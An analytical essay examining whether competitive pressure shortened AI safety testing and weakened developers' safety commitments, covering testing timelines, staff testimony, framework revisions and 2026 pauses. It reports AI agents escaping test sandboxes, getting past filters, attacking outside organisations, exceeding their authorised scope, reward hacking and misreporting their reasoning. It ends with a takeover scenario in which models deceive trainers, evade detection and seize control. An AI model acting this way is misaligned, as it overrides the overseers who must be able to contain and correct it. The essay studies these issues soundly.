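The best documented case of a deadline shortening a safety test is OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o in spring 2024, which The Washington Post reported that July. OpenAI had recently adopted a safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards it requires before it trains or releases more capable models, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it. Three people who knew about the events said that members of the safety team felt pressed to hurry through the new tests to meet a May launch date that the company's leaders had set. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

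A representative of the team that ran the tests, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed much of this. He said the team had enough time to complete the tests in a single week, but he called the timing "squeezed" and said it was "just not the best way to do it". He also said that in April he and senior leaders had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests revealed anything alarming. By his account, the team rehearsed the process, lined up human evaluators in several cities, and warned OpenAI's safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results. A company spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future.

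The critics and the company therefore agree on the most important point, that the testing had to fit the launch date. Few other cases have such good evidence of a cause. But employees expected the model to pass, and nothing in the article suggests that another month would have changed the result. Because there was a fallback version, a bad result wouldn't necessarily have delayed the launch, so the team had less reason to explain one away. The article doesn't establish why the leaders chose May, so the case is evidence about deadlines and only indirectly about competition.

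"Testing time" can also mean several things. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes OpenAI's system card, according to which outside experts looked for faults in versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. About ten weeks of that came before the launch on 13 May, and the testing continued for more than a month afterwards. The one-week and ten-week figures are both correct, but they refer to different tests.

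In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper's eight sources included staff and outside testers (TechBriefly, *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns*, 2025). Testers had been able to spend six months on GPT-4. One current tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

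OpenAI responded that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reported. A former technical employee complained that OpenAI tested unfinished versions of its models and then released different ones. OpenAI said the versions were nearly identical.

With eight sources, it is fairly safe to believe that many tests had become shorter, but the reason is less certain. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that, according to the sources, the tests had also become less thorough and had fewer resources. This counts against OpenAI's explanation, automation, which on its own should have left the tests covering at least as much as before. The article also places the change in the context of OpenAI's efforts to keep its competitive edge, but this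 doesn't prove that competition was the cause. A growing company can neglect its safety tests because it has too few qualified people to run them, even without a close competitor.

### How long do testers get in 2026?

Developers often let outside organisations test a model before its release, and sometimes publish how long the testers had. miclchen collected these figures up to April 2026. The table shows some of them for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and SecureBio, which studies biological risks.

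| Model | Release | Tester | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
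| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR's time with OpenAI's models roughly tripled between September 2024 and August 2025, which is unexpected given the Financial Times report. OpenAI may have given METR more time while giving its own staff less. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell by about half, but three releases are too few to show a trend. The figures therefore don't show testing getting steadily shorter. They do show that testers rarely get the minimum of 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls appropriate for most tests of serious risks. Even the three weeks for GPT-5 come to only 15 business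 days. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) likewise gives one developer's longest period of continuous outside access as between two and three weeks.

Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the list, and miclchen, who checked only some of the entries, advises readers to consult the original sources. Many developers published no figures, and those that did may have been unusually generous or honest.

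A shortage of time has affected safety testing at least once. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment. Nobody knows whether Apollo would have found anything, and Anthropic had other evidence about the model. Still, this case is closer than most to what the social dynamics argument predicts, because people who would have liked more testing went ahead with less.

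Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complains that UK AISI couldn't properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's protections against misuse for hacking, so outsiders had only OpenAI's word that they worked. That is a serious gap, but it isn't evidence of haste by itself, because checks can fail for other reasons.

In July 2026, some testers said they still had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Testers also often had to share one connection to the model, with a limit on its use. Suppose a test needs 100,000 answers from a model and the limit is 5,000 a day. The test takes 20 days, so a tester with eight days can finish 40% of it. Doubling the limit would help as much as doubling the time, and it wouldn't delay the launch.

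Launch dates don't easily explain the usage limits, because a company that badly wanted thorough tests but couldn't move its launch would presumably raise the limits first. Companies may keep the limits because computing power is expensive. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily and testers have to "stay on their good side". He thinks this explains both the short testing periods and the limits. If he is right, testers get little time partly because they can't insist on more, and a developer with no rivals might treat them the same way.

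### Long hours and unspecified pressures

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI for about a year from May 2024, describes working there in unusual detail in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). During that year, the company grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000. He writes that everything breaks at that speed, including communication and reporting structures. The growth also meant that roughly two thirds of the staff had been there for less than a year. If testing standards had slipped before the newer employees arrived, most of them would not have known the earlier standards.

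French-Owen's last big project was Codex, a tool that writes software. A team of about 17 built and launched it in seven weeks. He had come back early from paternity leave to help. He worked most weekends and until 11 or midnight most nights, then got up at 5:30 with a newborn. The night before the launch, five of them worked until 4 a.m. and were back in the office at 8 for the announcement. He mentions pressure to launch a coding product and says OpenAI paid close attention to Meta, Google and Anthropic.

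French-Owen calls the launch one of the highlights of his career and writes that everyone he met at OpenAI was trying to do the right thing. He found more people working on safety than critics suppose, though they worked mostly on practical problems, such as hate speech and AI helping people make biological weapons, and less on AI systems that seek power. His account is good evidence that well-meaning people at OpenAI worked under great pressure, but it doesn't show that the pressure made them less careful, because he never mentions anyone skipping or shortening a safety check. Exhausted people do make mistakes, though, and he may have been less likely to notice them because he enjoyed the sprint.

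Other testimony does connect the pressure with safety. William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, said on a podcast quoted by The Washington Post that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had resigned in February 2024, so the pattern he described began before the GPT-4o tests. His statement is more useful than most because he gave a cause, but it is still one person's judgement of other people's work.

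Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic whose work included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, also wrote about pressure when he resigned in February 2026. In his letter, which he posted as *Why I Left Anthropic*, he praised his colleagues' sincerity and kindness, and wrote that within the organisation "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

The letter attracted a lot of attention but gives few details. Sharma doesn't say where the pressures came from, which decisions they affected or whether people gave in to them. He says he saw the same difficulty in himself and in society generally, so he may have meant something much broader than commercial competition. In a footnote, he mentions two internal documents that go into more detail, one of them about using transparency and accountability to strengthen Anthropic's safety mission. He would like to share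 them but says confidentiality agreements prevent him. The letter is sincere and Sharma was in a good position to know, but it is almost useless for working out what caused what.

In September 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, collected testimonies about work at AI companies, including a claim that building models earns more praise than caution does. This pressure would continue even when no launch is near. It could arise because people who build a model can show its users and test scores, whereas a safety researcher who prevents an accident has no visible result to show. French-Owen's account of OpenAI partly fits the claim. He writes that the company has mostly promoted people for having good ideas and carrying them out, and that researchers tend to neglect problems they consider boring or already solved. They could easily see repeating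 last year's safety test on this year's model that way.

People can be careful even when they get little praise for it. Nurses and aircraft mechanics, for example, do careful work that people mostly notice when it goes wrong. Researchers could test whether praise matters by comparing how quickly safety staff and product staff with similar experience get promoted, and whether people move from safety to product work more often than the reverse.

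### Doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Axios cited more than two dozen sources, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Staff were debating whether to restrict future models to internal use, and even whether to train new ones at all. They worried that models were learning to cheat in training to earn rewards, and that the most advanced ones sometimes gave misleading accounts of their own reasoning. Some employees thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

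More than two and a half years before the 2026 report, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report on the same concerns among staff. The 2026 report is more specific about what people feared, but its sources are anonymous, and its "many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff.

Some of the sources feared that executives would choose profits over safety. This part of the reporting is closest to the social dynamics argument, but it has the least support because it is a prediction. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn...* (2026) points out that Axios neither named the employees nor included an executive's response to the charge. Even if they are right, the executives' motive might be self-interest rather than pressure on well-meaning people.

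In some ways, the report is evidence of caution. The companies hadn't released the models, and employees were openly arguing inside the companies for holding them back. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). But employees would have had less reason to talk to reporters if they were confident that their managers would listen.

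Parekh, who writes a newsletter about the AI industry, adds that these employees see things that ordinary users can't. One research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, in about 36 hours. He estimates that a customer using the $200-a-month plan to its limit would get about 3 million in the same time. Staff may be more frightened because they know more, but outsiders without the same access can't easily check whether those fears are reasonable.

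Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If that is right, a company could give in to competitive pressure without launching anything, by speeding up its own research with a model it doesn't trust.

### What caused the testing accidents?

In 2026, several developers disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems, partly because staff had misconfigured the test environments. These environments are supposed to keep a model away from the real internet, or at least from anything it could damage. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concluded that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. Testing a model for longer just before launch does not protect against an accident during the test.

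Haste may have caused these accidents, but neither Axios nor IBTimes UK reports that a company blamed haste, too few staff or unclear responsibility. Misconfiguring a computer is a typical mistake for a tired person, and a second person with time to check would often catch it, but people also make this mistake when they have plenty of time. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), many experts thought the incidents raised questions about practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Those questions are a reason to investigate the practices, but they don't show that haste caused the accidents.

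Accidents could also become more common because models are becoming more capable. Suppose a test environment has a gap that only a skilled hacker could find. A weak model may run in it a thousand times without incident, while the first strong model may escape on its first day. The number of accidents would then rise even if the staff were as careful as before, although staff who knew that the new model was much stronger should probably have checked the environment again.

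Internal records could help to separate these explanations. They might show whether anyone was assigned to check that the environment was closed, whether that person did so, and whether anyone had asked for more time. Records of earlier, smaller escapes would be especially useful. If staff had seen models reach places they shouldn't and had recorded this as a minor fault, that would closely resemble the normalisation of deviance at NASA. The Presidential Commission could trace that pattern because it had years of memos and flight reviews.

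### Who speaks and who stays quiet

Almost all the testimony comes from people who chose to give it, and unhappy employees have more reason than contented ones to resign in public or call a journalist. French-Owen is an exception to this pattern. He wrote his account partly because he thought there were too few first-hand descriptions of OpenAI's culture.

Other pressures keep critics quiet. Sharma cites confidentiality agreements, and in June 2024 several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from such agreements so they could warn the public about risks. The Washington Post's sources feared retaliation. *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic employees must stay for six months before they own their shares, and that Coxon left after four. Employees who want their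 shares therefore have a reason to wait, and once they own them, a reason to protect the company's value. Outside testers also worry about criticizing a company, because it can refuse to let them test its next model.

Because these forces push in opposite directions, the number of critics is very weak evidence of how common their view is. At a company with 3,000 employees, 24 people would talk to reporters if 60 employees (2%) thought safety work was badly rushed and 40% of them talked. The number would also be 24 if 1,200 employees (40%) thought so and only 2% of them talked. A newspaper would print much the same story in either case.

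More people speak up when their colleagues do. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, had 1,134 signatures when the user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of them on 28 July 2026. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta both signed. So some people who still work at these companies, and not only those who have quit, are concerned about the pace of AI. Yet 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, even though some of their most senior colleagues had signed openly.

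Testing and launch dates would be more useful than further testimony because they don't depend on who is willing to talk. For each model, a developer could publish when it set the launch date, when testers received the version it planned to release, and when testing ended. With these dates for a dozen models, outsiders could see how often developers delayed a launch to allow more testing and how often they cut testing short to keep the launch date.

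## Do safety commitments hold when they become costly?

An AI developer's promise to wait for safeguards delays nothing until its models are dangerous enough to need them. The promise starts to matter when the safeguards are late and a rival is about to launch. If the social dynamics argument is right, we should expect developers to weaken their promises around then, even if they made them sincerely. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their safety frameworks to allow for what rivals do. Yet in the second half of 2026, both held back work they could have continued.

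### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on those laboratories use for dangerous microbes, and listed the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic's models reached a level before the safeguards were ready, the company had to pause training more powerful ones, whatever its rivals were doing. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

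In a 2024 revision, Anthropic added a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government for regulation.

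Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on publishing roadmaps of planned safety work and regular Risk Reports.

If the safeguards for a new model were two months late, the 2023 policy would have required a two-month pause. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would first consider how far ahead it was, and it could carry on if a rival was three weeks behind. Version 3.0 doesn't put a number on a "significant" lead, but Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The new condition for pausing is therefore least likely to be met in a close race, which is when the race models predict the most pressure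 to cut safety.

Anthropic relied partly on the replaceability argument, that less careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals, saying that it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold and that a single company could hardly achieve the strictest security levels without government help.

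Those other reasons are plausible, but they don't explain the whole change. If Anthropic had only found its thresholds too vague, it could have redrawn them and kept the pause. Making the pause depend on its lead was a response to competition, as Anthropic said. This is clear evidence that competitive pressure shapes a developer's rules. It doesn't establish that Anthropic became less careful in practice. Showing that would require a model that the old policy would have stopped and the new one allowed.

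The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also says it will keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably compared with the other developer's.

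The argument that safeguards matter less when another model lacks them works fairly well for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from one unguarded model, guarding a second model of the same ability prevents less harm. But the argument is a poor fit for misalignment, because a second misaligned model adds to the danger.

The clause could also let the least careful developer set everyone's standard. If OpenAI required ten safeguards and a rival launched with four, OpenAI could drop to five and still be more protective than the rival. Any developer with a similar clause could follow, and no one would be breaking a promise. But the clause doesn't require OpenAI to lower its safeguards, and outsiders should find out if it does, because it has to announce the change.

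### What the companies held back in 2026

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described its August pause, which Axios also reported. The Press Trust of India and the Associated Press covered the September pause, and Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, covered the shelved release. Information about Anthropic's decisions comes mainly from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November.

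| Decision | Trigger | Length | What the company gave up | What continued | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Its agents' attack on another AI company | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Training time | Work on GPT-6 Astra that met stricter controls | OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models (September) | An agent got past an internet filter during training | No end date | Training and research time | Work on less capable models | OpenAI's own account |
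| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Internal tests | No end date | An October launch | GPT-6 Astra stayed available | Whether the model goes on sale |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | Higher safety and security standards | At least six weeks | Part of any lead over rivals | Smaller research projects and product launches | A statement in its share prospectus |
| Anthropic waits before using new models in capabilities research (November) | Each new model that advances the frontier | 14 days | Research time | Safety, security and alignment work | Nothing yet, unless evaluators report on it |

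On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack. In August it paused only the reinforcement learning aimed at preparing models for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, six days later. The pause shows that a serious incident can interrupt training, but OpenAI still launched its flagship within seven weeks of the discovery.

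The September pause sounds broader, but its wording is ambiguous. OpenAI said it would pause "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, other than the run it had already stopped. Tool use includes browsing the web and running programs. If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, pretraining could have continued, because a model doesn't need tools to predict text. The press generally read the statement as a pause in training the latest models. OpenAI would also decide when to end the pause, since it said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

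OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to reconcile with the social dynamics argument. The company gave up a planned launch, apparently because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI had set GPT-4o's launch date first and fitted the tests around it.

Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, six days before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz judged that Opus 5.5 made Anthropic's products clearly the best available, at least until OpenAI's next models. If this opinion is roughly right, OpenAI withheld an upgrade when it had good commercial reasons to want one.

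A less flattering explanation is that a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. Businesses don't want an AI agent that accesses systems without permission, and OpenAI could expect lawsuits and more government attention if one did. GPT-6 Astra was also less than a month old, so OpenAI still had a new model to sell. Commercial and safety reasons favored the same choice here, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI would sacrifice for safety when the two conflict.

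### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei said that Anthropic would move the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to protect its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from theft and to improve alignment. He said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, he estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over China.

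Anthropic seems to be using the delay for safety and security work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September, so 100 people is only about 2% of the company, but it could be a much larger share of the people who know how to train a frontier model, who are the hardest to spare.

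The delay didn't stop Anthropic from selling new products. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company postponed the general release of some other advanced models, which hadn't met its standards, and limited internal use of one while tests continued. Those decisions may have cost more in the short run than the pretraining delay, since a model that is ready for customers can earn money immediately.

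#### Can anyone check the delay?

The technology blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. Anthropic wrote the schedule, announced the change to it, and will decide when the safety work is good enough. A company that had fallen behind for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or a failed experiment, could call the same delay restraint.

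Anthropic's prospectus answers part of this objection. A prospectus describes a company to people who may buy its shares, and the company can face legal penalties for false statements in it. In the one it filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to better protect its weights against theft. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that Anthropic did delay something. The filing also makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay for the November essay, though the essay emphasizes alignment more than the prospectus did.

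The same document lists safety measures as a risk to investors because they "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports. Tech Trenches emphasizes that the delay was described as a risk before the shares were listed and as leadership afterwards. Both descriptions can be true, because a delay can hurt the company and still help others. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, who says that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Investors can therefore learn from the warning what might happen, but very little about what Anthropic expects.

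Outsiders have even less evidence about the 14-day wait. After training a new model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it to improve future models' capabilities, but it can use the model for safety, security and alignment work immediately. Much research fits both categories. Better ways to find a model's mistakes, for example, can make it both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic hasn't promised to publish a record of how it uses each model during the two weeks. The outside evaluators now working inside the company could inspect such a record if they have access to it.

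#### What six weeks might cost

Nobody has published an estimate of what the delay will cost Anthropic, but the company's accounts give a rough idea. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the new model would have raised sales by 10%, launching it six weeks later would cost about $780 million. At the end of June, Anthropic had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it raised another $81 billion by selling shares in November.

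The calculation leaves out customers who switch to a rival and stay there. That could matter a lot, because according to Yeni Şafak, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before the filing. The calculation also assumes that a six-week delay to pretraining will delay the launch by six weeks, but the launch may slip by less if staff can shorten later stages. Anthropic could probably absorb the loss, but the same delay might put a start-up with only a few months' money left out of business.

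#### The share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, but this does not prove that investors thought the delay would cost the company little or even help its business. Investors who had read the prospectus already knew about a delay of more than a month. The essay also contained other news, including proposals for legislation, and OpenAI published its own call for limits on superintelligence that day.

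Tech Trenches also mentions that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. The price was up about 7% in the morning and more than twice that by the close, which fits late buying by index funds but doesn't prove it. The shares had also been trading for only 11 days, so nobody knew what a normal day looked like.

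The rise counts against the idea that investors would immediately punish a modest delay. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), critics argue that trillions of dollars in incentives to advance the frontier will always outweigh the push for safety. That may be true over several years, but the pressure produced no visible penalty on 30 November. If investors did welcome the delay, that would support Amodei's claim that companies can compete on safety, but it would also make the delay a weaker test of whether Anthropic accepts losses.

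### A slower start to faster progress

Three and a half weeks before Amodei announced the delay, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had invited METR in, shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had been a year earlier.

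The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is the most precise figure. METR's overall range was wider, at about 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause, and thought AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

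Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with a company moving only twice as fast, but both could be true, because a programmer who finishes a day's coding in 40 minutes may still wait a week for an experiment to run. People also often misjudge how long a job would have taken without help, and METR treated this evidence cautiously.

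Outsiders would have found much of this hard to see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The unreleased models made the acceleration clear. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, so it kept working on more capable models while Amodei was calling for a slower pace.

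Six weeks is a rather small delay compared with the acceleration. At 1.9 times the 2025 pace, even if Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would have brought about as much progress as 1.7 years at the 2025 pace.

Research did not stop either. While pretraining waits, staff can keep finding better training methods, and the January model will benefit from whatever they discover. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that the pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly understates the effect. He projects a larger effect from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would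 arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

These figures come from a speculative model, and Lifland's group wants a full pause, so he has a reason to find small measures inadequate. But his main point doesn't depend on the exact figures. Delaying one stage of the work while the others continue holds up the whole for much less time than it holds up that stage.

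How long the delay postpones danger is the wrong measure of whether commitments hold, though, because a company can give up a lot for a small reduction in risk, or sometimes very little for a large one. Anthropic's delay might lose it customers while barely changing when dangerous systems arrive. It could also do more good than Lifland's figure implies, because better protection against theft is valuable even if the model arrives at almost the same time.

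METR's work also tested a written commitment, Anthropic's policy, which includes an early-warning threshold for AI that greatly speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the November report, saying that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

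The evidence was uncertain, and Anthropic had given METR the access it needed to disagree, so disagreement about a threshold doesn't mean Anthropic broke a commitment. But a company under pressure doesn't need to break a commitment if it can reasonably interpret an unclear result in its own favour. The Challenger engineers faced the same problem when NASA treated ambiguous data as permission to launch.

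Readers also can't follow most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Not helping other developers speed up is a good safety reason for the redactions, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. METR did keep the right to say when a finding depended on redacted material.

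### When restraint happened

Most of the restraint in 2026, including OpenAI's two pauses, followed incidents. At the end of August, Anthropic said that it too had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks, after its models had broken into real organisations during tests. No incident directly triggered the pretraining delay, but it had some connection to the summer's events. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had urged every frontier company to act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it.

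Incidents give companies more reason to be cautious. Stopping training, which would have looked slow before an incident, looks responsible afterwards, and continuing risks lawsuits, hearings and angry staff. A company that shows restraint at that point may have good intentions, but it doesn't need them. Waiting for an incident before showing restraint also offers little protection against a danger whose first visible incident is itself a catastrophe.

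The pattern also fits a race in which developers hold back when they see others do so. OpenAI had paused training in August and again in September before Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay in October. By then, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had all supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to The Indian Express. None of this was binding, so the delay still counts as unilateral restraint. But Anthropic had much better reason than in February to think that its main rivals wouldn't just try to get ahead. The order of events doesn't show whether that affected the decision, and Anthropic hasn't published its internal discussions.

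Anthropic's statements about acting alone don't entirely agree. In September, the only step Amodei committed the company to take alone was admitting outside evaluators, and he wrote that common limits on the pace of progress would need coordination. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic wouldn't limit the pace of frontier development on its own, and that its business would lose to rivals if it failed to automate AI research. Yet a month later the company adopted the 14-day wait, a small limit on automated AI research. In this case it did more than it had promised, which one wouldn't expect from the social dynamics argument.

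The longest example came before the summer's incidents. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that Amodei later wrote on X that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Four months is a substantial delay, and OpenAI wasn't visibly slowing down at the time. But the estimate is Amodei's own, and he made it months afterwards. By his account, Anthropic also had a lead of several months, so the case is consistent with version 3.0 of its policy, which still allows for delay when the company is well ahead.

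Anthropic therefore seems to have shown restraint when it could do so fairly easily. In February it had a lead, and in November it had a popular new model, a great deal of cash and rivals who had recently stopped some of their own work. The best counterexample is OpenAI, which shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when it was arguably behind, although the fault that stopped the launch would also have worried its customers. No developer in these cases accepted a long delay while a competitor pulled clearly ahead, which is the situation that both companies' written exceptions cover.

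Anthropic could face something close to that situation in January 2027, when it has to decide whether its security and alignment work is good enough to begin pretraining. If a rival has launched a clearly better model by then and Anthropic extends the delay anyway, it will have accepted a competitive disadvantage that was mostly absent from the earlier cases. If it begins on time, it may simply have finished the work. Outsiders could tell whether it had only if Anthropic had written down beforehand what the work had to achieve and let its evaluators confirm that the work met that standard.

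## Would ordinary pressure be enough to cause a catastrophe?

When a company rushes out software, it usually ships bugs that engineers fix after customers complain. The last premise of the social dynamics argument is that once AI is capable enough, the same lack of care could cause a catastrophe. Whether that is true depends on what AI systems will be able and inclined to do, and on whether people will notice a mistake in time to correct it, so evidence about rivals and deadlines can't establish it.

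### A disaster that nobody chooses

One detailed account of how this might happen is an invented story by Karnofsky (2023), in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, which he published on his blog, Cold Takes. He wrote it to help readers picture the danger and thought it very unlikely that the details would match the future. He also assumed that the world would do little to prepare. The story goes roughly like this:

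1. Companies sell AI for everyday jobs such as customer service. The models sometimes give false information, unsafe advice or offensive replies. Companies train them not to, complaints fall, and some people conclude that the market takes care of safety.
2. AI becomes about as helpful to a research team as a top scientist. It does much of the work of improving AI, and some safety research too, but safety research gets far less money and attention.
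3. Companies give models open-ended goals, such as designing a car that outsells the current ones, and reward results that look good to human judges. Some models fake data, steal money through security holes or emotionally manipulate the people training them.
4. Companies train the models against whatever misbehaviour they catch. Recorded incidents become very rare, but the models have really learned to avoid getting caught.
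5. Businesses and governments use AI to manage company finances, propose laws and run fleets of drones. Other AI systems build and train many of these systems.
6. Alarming things happen. An AI robs a bank, for example, because AI systems inside the bank have switched off its security. People disagree about what this means, and by the time they have diagnosed one incident, developers have greatly improved on the system responsible.
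7. AI systems end up making all the important decisions, and people can't take control back.

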